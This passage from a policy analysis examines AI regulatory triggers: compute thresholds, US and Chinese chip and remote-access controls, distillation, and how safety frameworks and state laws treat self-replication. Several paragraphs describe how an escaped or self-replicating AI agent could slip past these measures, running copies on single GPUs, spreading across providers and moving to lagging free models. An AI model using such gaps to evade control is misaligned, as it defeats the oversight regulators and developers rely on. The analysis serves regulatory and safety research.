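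Because of these two trends, a regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise the threshold, while one who worries about a fixed level of dangerous ability should lower it. California's legislators chose to cover the most advanced models, but they acknowledged in SB 53 that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. They also made the threshold harder to change. An earlier draft let the state's Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly's *SB 53* analysis. Officials can now only recommend changes, starting by January 2027.

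### Controls on chips and technology

Export controls, by contrast, limit who can get the hardware rather than what a developer does with it. The United States requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports that officials confirmed in May that the requirement covers those companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for licensed sales to China. For each product, total shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the recipient has to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

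Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any, which left a large gap in the rules. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

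China proposed controls of its own in October, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying some models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so foreigners could still collect a Chinese model's outputs. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so the base models that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have released would stay available. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. This licensing could matter a good deal for distillation and substitution, which depend on a supply of good free models, many of them Chinese.

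American proposals against distillation have mostly come from outside Congress. In an April 2026 memo, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distillers can sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and can deliberately remove safeguards, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Just Security argues that the government has to act because companies' technical defences don't change the incentive to distil. *DeepSeek Distillation and AI IP Theft*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends combining export controls with controls on remote access to chips.

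The White House memo did not mention chip restrictions. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, suggests this may have been because President Trump was about to meet President Xi. Companies also have mixed motives. A memo from Fudan University points out that when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation, it also argued for export controls on chips.

### Whether chip limits still bind

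The main argument for still limiting the chips of a developer that can buy a leading model's answers is that those answers replace only part of the computing. Someone still has to train the base model, and reinforcement learning needs chips to generate the student model's own attempts. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, which favours government action, accepts that distillation may not help with this.

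Serving a model to many users takes chips as well. Suppose that a million agents each process a million tokens a day with a model that has 32 billion active parameters. That takes

2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 6.4 × 10²² FLOP a day.

In under seven weeks, this would add up to as much compute as Kimi K2's entire training run, and having an archive of another model's answers would not reduce that amount.

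The strongest evidence that chips still matter despite distillation comes from Moonshot, a company that the limits affect. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, likewise describes China's shortage of computing power as large and growing.

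The argument that the controls have gaps is also sound. A student model's training set is a small text file that customs officers won't inspect. IAPS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent more than $18 billion on research computing since 2024, and a distiller gets some of the benefit without paying for the experiments. Wildeford adds in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the gains can compound, because a better model also helps its developer do the next round of research.

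Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving in compute suggests how much such savings weaken the controls. The saving is large, but even with it, a company with a tenth of its rival's chips would still be well behind, and tighter limits would still hurt it.

Chip controls hardly restrict an AI acting alone. It could run a 27-billion-parameter copy on one chip and distil a student model on eight in about a week, and neither is likely to count as significant computing power. The exception is customer checks, which could obstruct an agent with a false identity as well as a Chinese company if the new rule leads data centres to find out who is really renting their chips.

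### Self-replication in safety frameworks

Companies also have their own written policies on which model abilities would lead them to add safeguards or delay a release. Self-replication was prominent in these policies until Anthropic replaced its threshold with a "checkpoint" in October 2024 and OpenAI moved the subject to a list of research topics in April 2025. A model that reached Anthropic's checkpoint would get more testing, but this would not automatically lead to stricter safeguards.

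OpenAI's reason was that it wanted to formally track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It judged that autonomous replication did not yet meet all of these criteria. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report makes the related argument that an escaped copy would have little potential to cause a catastrophe and might well run out of money.

Palisade's experiment weakens OpenAI's case on two points. It measures replication directly, with a success rate that other researchers can compare across models, and no one can recall a weights file once strangers have it. The companies' best remaining argument is about severity, because no test has shown that copies could support themselves or do great harm. They could also argue that a model able to break into servers would already have passed a threshold for hacking, so a separate threshold for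 replication would add little.

That position is harder to defend if METR is right that the risk from misalignment is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited. Companies would then need to know when those limits disappear, and a threshold for self-replication would be one way to find out.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, gives the subject more weight. It lists self-replication among the abilities companies should consider when assessing systemic risk, and loss of control among the risks they must always assess. Companies that sign it also agree to report a serious security breach involving self-exfiltration within five days. This duty applies even if nobody is hurt, unlike California's clause on stolen weights.

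California and New York law addresses self-replication indirectly. Both states require large developers to set thresholds for abilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", and the listed causes include a model evading its developer's control. But the risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company that believes escaped copies would soon run out of money could reasonably conclude that self-replication alone doesn't meet this definition.

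### Other possible triggers

A threshold on inference compute would apply to running a model rather than training it. One clear advantage is that it would count the extra computation during use, which increasingly improves models' abilities and which a training total leaves out. It could also cover large-scale reinforcement learning and a large population of copies in one data centre. But a single copy of a 27-billion-parameter model needs one GPU. A threshold low enough to include that copy would cover nearly every business that rents a GPU, and copies spread across many providers would each look like a small customer.

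Laws can also regulate the developer instead of the model. California and New York do this in part with their $500 million revenue test, and the original RAISE Act used spending on compute. Revenue is easy to check and doesn't depend on how a company trained its model, so a law based on revenue alone would cover a large company's distilled models too. But it wouldn't cover a small company that distilled a dangerous model and published the weights, or an escaped AI, whose income would be small and probably hidden.

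Thresholds based on ability come closest to what regulators care about, and they work for a distilled student or a copy as well as for the original model. But ability is hard to measure. Tests come after training, and their results can depend heavily on the harness, as they did on PostTrainBench. A student can also match its teacher in mathematics while knowing far less about medicine, so the choice of test could decide whether the law applies.

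The EU already has a capability threshold in addition to its compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Kimi K2.5 shows why that power is useful. However, the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve. A free model six months behind the leaders might therefore never qualify, even if it could do everything that had worried regulators about the leaders six months earlier. An agent without its own weights would most likely move to a model of this kind.
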